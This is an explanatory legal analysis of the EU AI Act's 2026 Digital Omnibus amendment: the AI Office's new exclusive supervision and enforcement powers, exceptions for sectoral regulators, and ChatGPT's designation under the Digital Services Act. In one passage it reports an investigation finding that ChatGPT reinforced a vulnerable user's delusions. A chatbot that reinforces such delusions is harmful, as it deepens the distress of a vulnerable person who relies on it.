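# Enforcement powers added to the EU AI Act by the 2026 Digital Omnibus

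## The AI Act, its regulators and the 2026 amendment

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The EU first amended it in July 2026, with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, or the Omnibus for short. The Omnibus is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin called this its most consequential change in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

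The Omnibus has only a few lines on the postponement and a much longer passage on enforcement. That passage rewrites Article 75 of the AI Act, which divides supervision of AI products among authorities, and adds Articles 75a to 75d. The new articles allow the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), to investigate companies, inspect their premises, accept binding commitments from them and fine them.

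### The layers of the Act

The Act's duties increase with the risk that a use of AI poses. In its overview page, *AI Act*, the European Commission sorts AI systems into four risk levels and notes that most pose little or no risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus added the ninth, which covers systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material and applies from 2 December 2026.

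High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, such as sorting CVs for recruitment, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Annex I lists EU product safety laws. A system also generally counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under one of those laws. The European Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. In the proposal that became the Omnibus, the Commission summarised the duties for high-risk systems as covering data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

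Transparency duties apply to much more ordinary products. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and deepfakes must be labelled, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). AI-generated content must also carry machine-readable marks.

The remaining layer covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address what the Act calls systemic risks. The European Commission's examples include large-scale harm from cyberattacks, chemical or biological incidents, and loss of control over the AI.

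### Models and systems, providers and deployers

A general-purpose AI model is a component that can be built into an AI system, which a person or a company can use. SpringLex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* reproduces the legal definition of the model, which focuses on generality and requires the model to be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's unofficial consolidation of the amended Act, gives the definition of a system, which focuses on outputs. A system is machine-based, works with some degree of autonomy, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

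The Act also distinguishes the companies involved. A provider develops a system or a model, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition excludes personal, non-professional activity, so someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer. "Operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others. A provider outside the EU falls under the Act once it places its system or model on the EU market.

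Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm uses that model to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain buys the tool to screen its applicants. The first company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk AI system, because recruitment is on the Annex III list. The supermarket chain is the deployer. If the model company also sells a chatbot under its own name, it is the provider of both a model and a system. This last case caused the trouble in the original Article 75.

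### Who enforced what before the Omnibus

As first adopted, the Act split enforcement between national authorities and EU bodies. AI systems were overseen mainly by national market surveillance authorities, which check that products on their market obey EU law. Each member state has to appoint at least one. According to the European Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, which describes the original arrangement, these authorities had powers over AI systems under both the prohibitions and the high-risk rules, while the AI Office supervised general-purpose models. Article 88 already gave the Commission exclusive competence over these models, so no national authority could act on them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, supervised AI systems that EU institutions use.

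The Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so a decision of the AI Office is legally a decision of the Commission.

In the recruitment example, the model company would have answered to the Commission for its model, while the software firm and the supermarket chain would have answered to a national authority. It was less clear who should supervise the model company's own chatbot. The chatbot is a system, so it seemed to fall under the national authorities, but the Commission regulates the underlying model and has most of the knowledge needed to judge the chatbot.

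If one company had developed both the model and the system, the original Article 75(1) empowered the AI Office to "monitor and supervise compliance" of that system with the Act, according to SpringLex's reproduction of the 2024 Official Journal, the EU's gazette. For that purpose, the Office was to have "all the powers of a market surveillance authority" under the Act and Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks.

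That left two gaps. The paragraph gave powers to the AI Office without explicitly taking any away from national authorities, so two regulators could in principle have claimed authority over the same chatbot. It also borrowed all of the AI Office's powers from a law written for product inspection, and contained no procedure of its own for opening a case, hearing the company or setting a fine.

How far the Omnibus changed the first point is debatable. Recital 31, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, refers to refining the AI Office's "exclusive competence", as though the Office already had that competence over systems whose provider also made the model. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, instead describes a significant expansion of the AI Office's powers. A 2025 working paper of the Council of the EU, where national governments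 vote on EU laws, is closer to the second view. It says the AI Office "takes over" such systems and assures member states that the resources they have already set aside will not be wasted. That assurance would make little sense if everyone had thought the AI Office already had sole authority over those systems. The second view also fits the wording of the old paragraph better.

The new Article 75(1) removes the doubt by making the AI Office "exclusively competent" for the systems it covers. The article also covers more systems than before, including those built on a model from another company in the same corporate group and AI built into the largest online platforms. The AI Office keeps the powers of a market surveillance authority, and Articles 75a to 75d now set out how it must use the main ones.

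The European Commission's *Article 75*, an annotated version of the amended text, marks no change in paragraphs 2 and 3, which cover cooperation over general-purpose AI systems. Under paragraph 3, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can still ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

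### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It argued for amending the Act mostly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were behind schedule, and so were many of the national authorities meant to check compliance. The EU's two data protection bodies gave a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, and the European Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026).

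Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June. Its resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), replaced the March amendments and matches the final act. The Council adopted the Omnibus on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed it in Strasbourg on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

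The Omnibus entered into force three days after publication, an unusually short wait. The AI Act itself had entered into force on the twentieth day. The wait was shortened because the high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. With a twenty-day wait, the Omnibus would have entered into force on 13 August, and those duties would have applied for eleven days before being postponed.

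The amended Article 113 postpones the main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III, sixteen months later than first planned, and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, a delay of twelve months. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

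### When the new powers became usable

The legal texts support 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Office could first use its new powers under the Omnibus. Some accounts give this date, but others give 27 July, including *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), a news item from the digital policy project CADE.

Articles 75 to 75d are now part of the AI Act, so the timetable in Article 113 of that Act determines when they apply. The final article of the Omnibus is headed "Entry into force and application", but it sets only the date of entry into force, the third day after publication. Someone who reads only that article can easily assume that everything in the Omnibus applied from 27 July.

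Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces that timetable from the consolidated text. The Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless an exception covers the provision in question. Articles 75 to 75d belong to Chapter IX, and the only part of that chapter among the exceptions is Article 78, on confidentiality. The Omnibus added an exception for 27 July, but only for Articles 102 to 110. The legislature could have included the AI Office's new powers in that exception if it had wanted them to apply on the same day.

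The European Commission, which holds the powers, also gave 2 August in its announcement as the start of enforcement, including the AI Office's supervision of systems whose provider also made the model and of AI built into very large platforms. Digital Policy Alert likewise lists the new powers as applicable from 2 August and treats the six days before that date as a grace period.

The original Article 75(1) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus replaced it on 27 July, so the AI Office could never use the old version.

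Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Commission's separate enforcement powers over general-purpose models also began on 2 August. For AI systems, the AI Office can enforce only duties that already apply, which for now excludes the main high-risk rules.

The amended Article 75 and the four new articles divide the subject as follows.

| Article | Subject |
|---|---|
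| 75 (amended) | Which AI systems the AI Office alone supervises, and how it works with national authorities |
| 75a (new) | Investigations, requests for information, inspections, and orders to give access to AI systems or keep data |
| 75b (new) | Commitments that a company offers and the AI Office makes binding |
| 75c (new) | Findings of non-compliance, fines, daily penalty payments and time limits |
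| 75d (new) | Rights of defence, access to the AI Office's file, and publication of decisions |

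## A model maker's own AI product

Suppose a company called Modelco trains a general-purpose AI model and builds a recruitment assistant on it. The assistant reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and Modelco sells it under its own name in all 27 EU countries. Under Article 75(1)(a) of the amended Act, the AI Office, rather than each country's national authorities, supervises the assistant because Modelco developed both the model and the assistant.

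The AI Office's authority does not depend on the size of the company or the risk level of the product. A free chatbot on Modelco's website that answers questions about vacancies would also come under the AI Office, provided it ran on Modelco's model. The AI Office also supervises Modelco as a deployer if Modelco uses the assistant to hire its own staff. A supermarket chain that buys the assistant remains under its national authority.

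### Moving the product to a sister company

If Modelco's parent company transfers the assistant to another subsidiary, Hireco, which sells it under the Hireco name, Hireco becomes the provider of the assistant because it is a separate legal person. Modelco remains the provider of the model.

Under the 2024 wording of Article 75, this transfer would have ended the AI Office's supervision of the assistant. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have had the same result, because it also required the "same provider". A corporate group could then have chosen its supervisor by choosing which subsidiary's name to put on the product. The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a draft of 12 February from the member state chairing the Council's talks, extended the rule to providers in the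 same undertaking. The final text does the same, so the AI Office still supervises Hireco's assistant.

Neither the Act nor the Omnibus defines "undertaking". In EU competition law, the word means an economic unit, which may include one company or several, and the usual test is whether one company decides how another behaves on the market. If one parent owns and directs both Modelco and Hireco, they almost certainly form one undertaking. If Modelco holds a tenth of Hireco's shares and has no say in its business, they do not, and national authorities supervise Hireco. A joint venture in which Modelco and an outside investor each hold half the shares is harder to classify. Article 75 and recital 31, which explains the rule, do not cover that case.

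Parliament preferred a different term, "group of undertakings", according to a negotiating table of 8 May 2026 that sets the three institutions' positions beside the agreed text (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, defines that term as a controlling undertaking and the undertakings it controls. The two terms give the same result for wholly owned subsidiaries, but the GDPR definition could at least have helped in interpreting Parliament's.

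### Products that stay with national authorities

Article 75(1)(a) has four exceptions under which national authorities, not the AI Office, supervise the product. The Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, confirms this in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Each exception applies to a product, not the whole company, so Modelco could have different supervisors for different products. The Commission would still supervise the model that those products share. The exceptions do not apply to the separate ground for AI built into very large platforms.

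The Commission proposed only one exception, and the Council added the others. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026), an explanatory note for national delegations, records the first addition, in January. The Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026) introduced the largest.

| Text | Who must have developed the model and the system | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
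| European Commission, November 2025 | The same provider | Annex I products |
| Council of the European Union, January 2026 | The same provider | Critical infrastructure added |
| Council of the European Union, 12 February 2026 | The same provider, or providers in the same undertaking | No change |
| Council of the European Union, 5 March 2026 | As in February | Systems provided by law enforcement, border and judicial authorities and financial institutions added |
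| Council's negotiating position | As in February | Judicial authorities removed; administration of justice added as a separate exception |
| Parliament's negotiating position | The same provider, or providers in the same group of undertakings | Annex I products and critical infrastructure only |
| Agreed text, May 2026 | The same provider, or providers in the same undertaking | The Council's four, with a new reference to Article 74(6) |

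Parliament could accept a shorter list of exceptions partly because its text gave the AI Office powers over these systems without making them exclusive, so national authorities would have kept theirs. Once the negotiators agreed to give the AI Office exclusive competence, national authorities could no longer supervise any product missing from the list. Recital 31, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, justifies the exceptions mainly by the existence of specific sectoral supervision.

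The exception for Annex I products fits that reasoning best. Suppose Modelco adds a module that checks applicants' heart traces for disease when a job requires medical clearance, and sells the module as a medical device. The EU's medical device rules are listed in Annex I, so the national authority for medical devices would normally supervise the module.

This exception covers AI systems "related to" Annex I products, whether or not the systems are high-risk. This matters because the Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under recital 7, an AI function that solely assists the user or adds convenience does not count as one. A voice guide that only explains the buttons on a heart monitor might therefore escape the high-risk rules but still be "related to" a medical device, which would put it outside the AI Office's jurisdiction. The text does not specify how close the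 relation must be.

The exception for critical infrastructure depends on what the system is for. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. If Modelco sells its recruitment assistant to an electricity company, the exception does not apply, because the assistant only ranks applicants. It would apply to a tool that used the same model to detect dangerous overloads and cut the power.

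The exception for the administration of justice also depends on how the system is used. Point 8 of Annex III covers systems that help courts to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems meant to influence elections or voting. Only the systems for courts fall within the exception. If Modelco adapted its assistant to summarise evidence in dismissal cases and suggest to judges how the law applied, a national authority would supervise that version. Article 74(8) requires that authority to be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. The AI Office would still supervise a Modelco product designed to sway voters, and the ordinary recruitment assistant if a court used it to hire clerks.

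The Council's draft of 5 March would have produced a different result for the version that assists judges, because it excluded only systems that judicial authorities provided, and Modelco is not one.

The European Data Protection Supervisor still oversees the AI systems of EU institutions, although the list in Article 75 does not mention them. Parliament wanted to state this in the article itself, but the negotiators relied on recital 31 and the existing rule in Article 74(9).

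### Systems provided by police, border authorities and banks

The remaining exception covers AI systems "provided by" law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions. It does not apply merely because a company sells a system to one of these bodies. If Modelco sells the police a tool for assessing evidence, Modelco is the provider and the AI Office supervises it. The police force is only a deployer, and a national authority supervises its use of the tool. If the AI Office needs access to the police force's data or AI system during an investigation, the national market surveillance authority must assist.

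Suppose instead that Modelco is a bank that trained its own general-purpose model. The exception applies to the bank's systems only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". That paragraph makes national financial supervisors responsible for high-risk AI systems that regulated financial institutions market or use in direct connection with their financial services. A system that decides which customers get a loan meets this condition, so the financial supervisor remains responsible for it. The bank's recruitment assistant is also high-risk, but hiring staff is not a financial service, so the AI Office supervises it. The AI Office would also supervise the bank's customer service chatbot, unless the chatbot did something high-risk.

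The wording is much harder to apply to the police and border authorities. On a literal reading, the condition about Article 74(6) applies to all three kinds of body, but Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions. A police force's system could never meet the condition, so the reference to the police would have no effect. The AI Office would then be the sole supervisor of any AI system that a police force built on its own general-purpose model.

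On another reading, the condition applies only to financial institutions, and national authorities keep authority over every system that police and border authorities provide. The drafting history supports this reading. The draft of 5 March covered financial institutions "subject to requirements regarding their internal governance, arrangements or processes" under EU financial services law, which could not have described a police force. The May agreement replaced that description with the reference to Article 74(6). The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an explanatory note of 6 March, also describes the exceptions as extending to law enforcement and border authorities, without any condition.

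The punctuation is evidence against the second reading. The May text had no comma before "insofar", which tied the condition closely to the financial institutions just before it. The final text, as consolidated by Osborne Clarke, adds one, which makes it easier to apply the condition to the whole list. The second reading is still stronger, because EU courts generally avoid interpretations that leave part of a provision without effect, and a comma is weak evidence that the legislature meant to put police systems under the AI Office. The drafters may also have meant to cite Article 74(8), which deals with certain high-risk uses in policing and border control, but left it out.

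Few police forces are likely to train a general-purpose model, so the question may rarely arise. It could still arise if a force commissions a model and a system from a contractor, because the force can then count as the provider of both.

### Reporting serious incidents

If a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision causes a serious incident, Article 75(1a) requires the provider to report it to the AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, the most likely kind of incident for a recruitment tool. For example, an update might make Modelco's assistant rank women below equally qualified men.

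Article 73, the ordinary rule on incidents, sets the deadlines. Modelco must report as soon as it establishes that the assistant caused the incident, or probably did, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit falls to ten days if someone has died, and to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states. A biased assistant on sale in 27 countries could well meet that description, which would leave Modelco only two days. Modelco may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. It must inform the authorities before changing the assistant in a way that could obscure the cause.

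The main change is who receives the report. Article 73 requires a provider to report to the authorities of the countries where the incident occurred. If Modelco is based in Ireland and its assistant has treated applicants in Spain and Poland unfairly, Modelco would ordinarily report to the Spanish and Polish authorities. Under Article 75(1a), it instead reports once to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. In this example, the information goes to the Irish authority, even if nobody in Ireland was affected.

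Article 75(1a) carries over a duty to tell national bodies that protect fundamental rights about incidents of this kind, so the news could reach Spain and Poland through them. It does not require the AI Office to inform the two countries' market surveillance authorities. The Council's drafts of 12 February and 5 March did not require the AI Office to pass reports to any market surveillance authority.

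These reporting duties will matter for the recruitment assistant only from 2 December 2027, when the rules that classify it as high-risk begin to apply.

### Assessment before sale

Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The provider normally arranges this with a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. For systems under the AI Office's supervision, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the assessment. The provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the tests and assessments to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect if the body does it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

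Modelco can assess its recruitment assistant itself, because outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems among the uses in Annex III (Recital 43). Many products under Annex I do need an outside assessment, but an exception excludes them from the AI Office's supervision. Among the systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75(1)(a), the new procedure therefore matters only for biometric systems.

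Modelco might come under it if the company added cameras that recognised visitors at job fairs by comparing their faces with photographs of past applicants. Even then, Article 43 would let Modelco do its own assessment if official technical standards covered all the requirements and the company had followed them in full.

The European Commission originally proposed to carry out these assessments itself, with the option of using notified bodies. The Council's draft of 5 March made using notified bodies compulsory. Under the original plan, the Commission could have approved a product before sale and later had to investigate whether it broke the law, which would have given the Commission an interest in defending its approval. Compulsory use of notified bodies reduces that conflict but does not remove it, because the Commission remains responsible for the assessment.

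## ChatGPT and AI built into very large platforms

The AI Office is also the sole supervisor of AI on the largest online services, whoever made the underlying model. This platform rule, in Article 75(1)(b), applies when an AI system is a very large platform or search engine, or is "integrated into" one. It is separate from the model-maker rule in Article 75(1)(a), which put Modelco's recruitment assistant under the AI Office because one company had developed both the model and the product.

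A service counts as very large once the Commission designates it under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Designated services include Google Search, TikTok, LinkedIn and the fashion retailer Zalando. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to be designated.

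### The Commission's decision

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* explains that ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service", an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms on the same day. Two days later, Mast (2026) noted in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that the Commission had not published the decision itself, so the early commentary relies on the press statement.

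OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. According to PPC Land (2026), that is more than Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, and less than half of Google Search, with 364 million. OpenAI's figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function. It is growing quickly. OpenAI reported 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

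Designation places extra duties on OpenAI under the DSA. The company must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, pay for yearly independent audits, keep a public archive of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. It has four months from notification to comply. The Commission puts the deadline at January 2027, while PPC Land gives the end of December 2026. The Commission's date is more authoritative because the period runs from its notification and it enforces the deadline.

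Under Article 75(1)(b), the AI Office's authority depends only on the Commission having designated the service. On that wording, the platform rule has applied to ChatGPT since its designation took effect, months before the extra DSA duties begin.

### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the legal definition of a search engine as an "intermediary service" that lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject and "returns results in any format".

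Supporters of the designation rely mainly on the wording about format. Vermeulen and Lemoine argued in 2023 that web access would make ChatGPT a search engine. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), they see the decision as evidence that the DSA can cover services that did not exist when the EU drafted it. They also value the access to data, which would let outside researchers study how ChatGPT chooses its sources and how those choices affect news publishers.

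Six months before the decision, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) similarly argued that a service's legal treatment should depend on what it does. The article also acknowledged the cost, citing estimates of $150 million to €260 million a year for a single large platform to comply, and warned that such costs could deter new competitors.

Recital 119 of the AI Act, quoted in Lorente and Gardhouse's *Between search and platform* (2026), offers some support. It anticipates that a chatbot may provide a search engine to the extent that it searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results into a single answer. Lorente and Gardhouse go further than the Commission, arguing that ChatGPT serves the same purpose when it answers from its training data alone. They also argue that it is partly a platform, because users can publish customised versions of it for others.

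The main objection concerns the word "intermediary". Marco Bassini of Tilburg University notes in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the DSA assumes a company that is essentially neutral towards other people's content. But a chatbot writes most of its own output. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023, as Lorente and Gardhouse report, that a generative model does not fit the DSA's category of hosting services because the model produces the text, even though the user asks for it.

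Mast takes a middle position. He considers the classification defensible, partly because many people use ChatGPT as a search engine, but says that some DSA rules do not fit a service that creates content.

The Commission's case is strong for answers that draw on a live web search, because the definition allows results in any format and recital 119 describes almost exactly this kind of product. Neither point fully answers Bassini's objection, because a company that writes the answers does not become an intermediary just because results can take any format. The case is weaker when ChatGPT answers without searching, because it is then not searching "all websites".

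Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are other people's content. Platform law generally shields companies from liability for what their users upload, so OpenAI might have claimed that protection for text its own model wrote.

The EU courts may have to settle the matter. Amazon and Zalando have both challenged their designations there, and OpenAI could do the same.

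### Which parts of ChatGPT the decision covers

The press statement refers to ChatGPT as a whole, but the user figure behind it counts only users of search. Bassini therefore thinks it is unclear whether the Commission will apply the DSA to the entire service. According to MLex, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps.

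Politico's reporting, which Stan relays, points to a narrow application of the DSA to ChatGPT. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the DSA should apply. If the user then discusses with ChatGPT whom to vote for, it may not, although misinformation could arise just as easily in that discussion.

The Commission has divided services in this way before. In January 2026, it designated only WhatsApp's public "channels" feature and left out private messaging, Reuters reported. Vermeulen and Lemoine give Snapchat as another example, since the Commission designated its social networking features but not its messaging. The phrase "to the extent that" in recital 119 also suggests that a chatbot is a search engine only while it searches.

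However, WhatsApp's channels are separate from its private chats, and users know which of the two they are using. ChatGPT's search has no such boundary. Searches can start automatically, so one conversation can move between searching and ordinary chat several times. An auditor would have trouble examining the search function alone.

A narrow designation might still cover the conversations indirectly. Article 34 of the DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design of its service and from any "related system", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one. In its statement, the Commission also claims the power to investigate related systems. The most likely outcome is that search remains the legal basis of the designation while the risk assessment extends to much of the chatbot.

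### One chatbot under two rules

The scope of the designation usually matters less for the AI Act. OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the model-maker rule has put the whole chatbot under the AI Office's supervision since 2 August 2026. OpenAI runs the service in the EU through OpenAI Ireland Limited, but a subsidiary it controls belongs to the same undertaking. The AI Office would still supervise ChatGPT if a court annulled the designation.

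The overlap matters when one of the four exceptions to the model-maker rule applies, such as the one for products under Annex I, because the platform rule has no exceptions.

Suppose OpenAI added a function to ChatGPT that read heart traces for signs of disease, and sold it as a medical device. Under the model-maker rule, a national authority would oversee the function because of the exception for Annex I products, as with Modelco's similar module. Under the platform rule, the AI Office would oversee it instead if it was integrated into the designated service. National authorities would still enforce the EU's medical device law, because the AI Office's sole authority covers only duties under the AI Act.

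The AI Office could also take over responsibility for outside assessments before sale. Under the model-maker rule, this responsibility matters only for biometric systems, but under the platform rule it could extend to a medical function inside ChatGPT.

Who supervises the heart-trace reader would depend on the scope of the designation. If it covers only ChatGPT's search function, OpenAI could argue that the reader belongs to the chatbot and is not integrated into the search engine. If that argument succeeded, the platform rule would not apply and the national authority would continue to supervise the reader.

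The literal reading, under which the exceptions limit only point (a) and not the platform rule, is the better one, even where it produces odd results. The article places the exceptions inside point (a). One could object that the legislature wanted specialised national authorities to keep their fields, and recital 31 does support leaving some systems with them. But recital 32, which explains the platform rule, mentions no exceptions and gives separate reasons for the rule: the reach of very large services, their potential to cause large societal harms, and the benefit of consistent enforcement alongside the DSA.

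### High-risk tools on other platforms

Suppose LinkedIn offered employers a tool on its website that ranked job applicants. Like Modelco's assistant, the tool would be high-risk, and the AI Office would supervise LinkedIn as its provider. The same rule for deployers would apply, so national authorities would supervise the employers, and the AI Office would supervise LinkedIn if it used the tool for its own hiring.

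None of the exceptions covers recruitment, so they do not apply to LinkedIn's tool, but a loan at an online checkout is a harder case. A bank might supply a designated marketplace with an AI system that decides which shoppers may pay in instalments. Article 74(6) of the AI Act would normally leave that system to the national financial supervisor. But if the system is integrated into the marketplace, Article 75(1)(b) gives the AI Office exclusive competence, and the bank, as provider, would answer to that office.

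The two provisions conflict, and the Act does not expressly rank them. The word "exclusively" favours the AI Office. The financial supervisor could reply that Article 74(6) is the more specific rule for banks and that the legislature protected the supervisor's role in the exceptions to the model-maker rule. Much would depend on what "integrated" means, which the Act does not define. A scoring system that runs inside the marketplace's checkout page fits the word better than a link that takes the shopper to the bank's website.

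### Features that run on another company's model

Suppose Zalando builds a shopping assistant on a model from an unrelated company and offers it on its website under its own name. The AI Office supervises Zalando as the provider of the assistant under the platform rule. The model-maker rule does not apply, because different companies developed the model and the assistant. The Commission already supervises the company that made the model. A smaller retailer that built an identical assistant on the same model would come under its national authority.

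The result changes if Zalando buys a finished assistant that a software firm sells under its own name. The software firm is then the provider, and the AI Office supervises it, even if it is small, because its product is part of a very large platform. Zalando is only a deployer and does not belong to the same undertaking as the software firm, so national authorities supervise Zalando's compliance with the AI Act under the last sentence of Article 75(1).

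A chatbot can also come under the platform rule without its own designation if it is part of a designated platform. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. X is already a designated platform, so Grok falls under the platform rule when it runs inside X. A separate Grok app would need to be covered on another basis, such as the model-maker rule.

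Supervision under the platform rule can also end. The Commission may withdraw a designation if a service falls below the user threshold, as it did for the adult site Stripchat in May 2025. Roblox had 46.6 million users when the Commission designated it, only 1.6 million above the threshold. If Roblox lost its designation, national authorities would take over supervision of a game-building assistant that ran on another company's model, even if the product had not changed.

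### How the AI Act and the Digital Services Act fit together

The DSA and the AI Act impose different duties on the same company. The DSA requires a very large service to examine its effects on society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, elections and mental health. The AI Act requires specific safeguards for certain products, such as documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other.

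Mast hopes the laws will complement each other, with the AI Act dealing with risks in the model and the DSA dealing with the service as people use it. The new Article 75 blurs that division, because the AI Office now supervises services as well as models. According to Bassini, the DSA fills a gap, because no other EU law required a company to assess systemic risks in an AI application, as opposed to the model inside it.

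Under Recital 32, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the DSA's risk assessments, countermeasures and audits are the "first point of entry" for AI systems on very large services. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

A New York Times investigation described by Lorente and Gardhouse found that ChatGPT strengthened a vulnerable user's delusions in one case. If OpenAI's first assessment shows that ChatGPT sometimes does this, OpenAI must propose measures to reduce the risk, and an independent auditor checks them. The Commission officials who enforce the DSA review the results. They may ask the AI Office whether the chatbot's behaviour falls under one of the AI Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on harmful manipulation. If the AI Office suspects that it does, it can open its own investigation.

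The recital does not oblige the AI Office to wait for the DSA process to finish, nor does it treat a good DSA assessment as proof that a company has obeyed the AI Act. For LinkedIn's recruitment tool, an assessment of effects on elections or public health would reveal little about whether the company had documented the tool properly.

Timing may cause more trouble than the recital suggests. Under the DSA, OpenAI must assess risks every year and before it launches functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Slaughter and May (2026) expect this to be harder for AI companies than for older platforms because AI companies change their models and features so often. The AI Office may be examining a different version of ChatGPT from the one an auditor has just reviewed.

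### Information and penalties

The AI Office and the officials who enforce the DSA are both part of the Commission, but they may not freely use each other's evidence. Under recital 32, they can use information from proceedings under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees". In the example, the AI Office would need OpenAI's consent to rely on the company's confidential answers to the DSA officials.

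Article 75a(8) is binding and stricter than the recital. It limits the use of information that the AI Office collects with its new powers to the purposes of the AI Act, with no exception for consent. In the Omnibus, only the recital covers information that moves from the DSA officials to the AI Office, and a recital is not binding on its own.

The restriction will probably slow the AI Office down more than it limits the evidence available, since the office can ask OpenAI for the same documents under its own powers. When DSA officials ask for the AI Office's opinion on a possible prohibition, they can hardly avoid revealing what worries them, and it is less clear what the office may do with that information. The recital restricts the use of information for supervision and enforcement, which could include using it to decide what to request. A company contesting an investigation might start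 by arguing that the office used information from DSA officials in this way.

The same conduct could also lead to two fines. The recital refers to *ne bis in idem*, the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence. It assumes that the authorities will exchange views, take account of earlier fines on the same provider for the same conduct, and keep the total proportionate to the seriousness of the breach. This is milder than the strictest form of the principle, which would rule out a second fine altogether.

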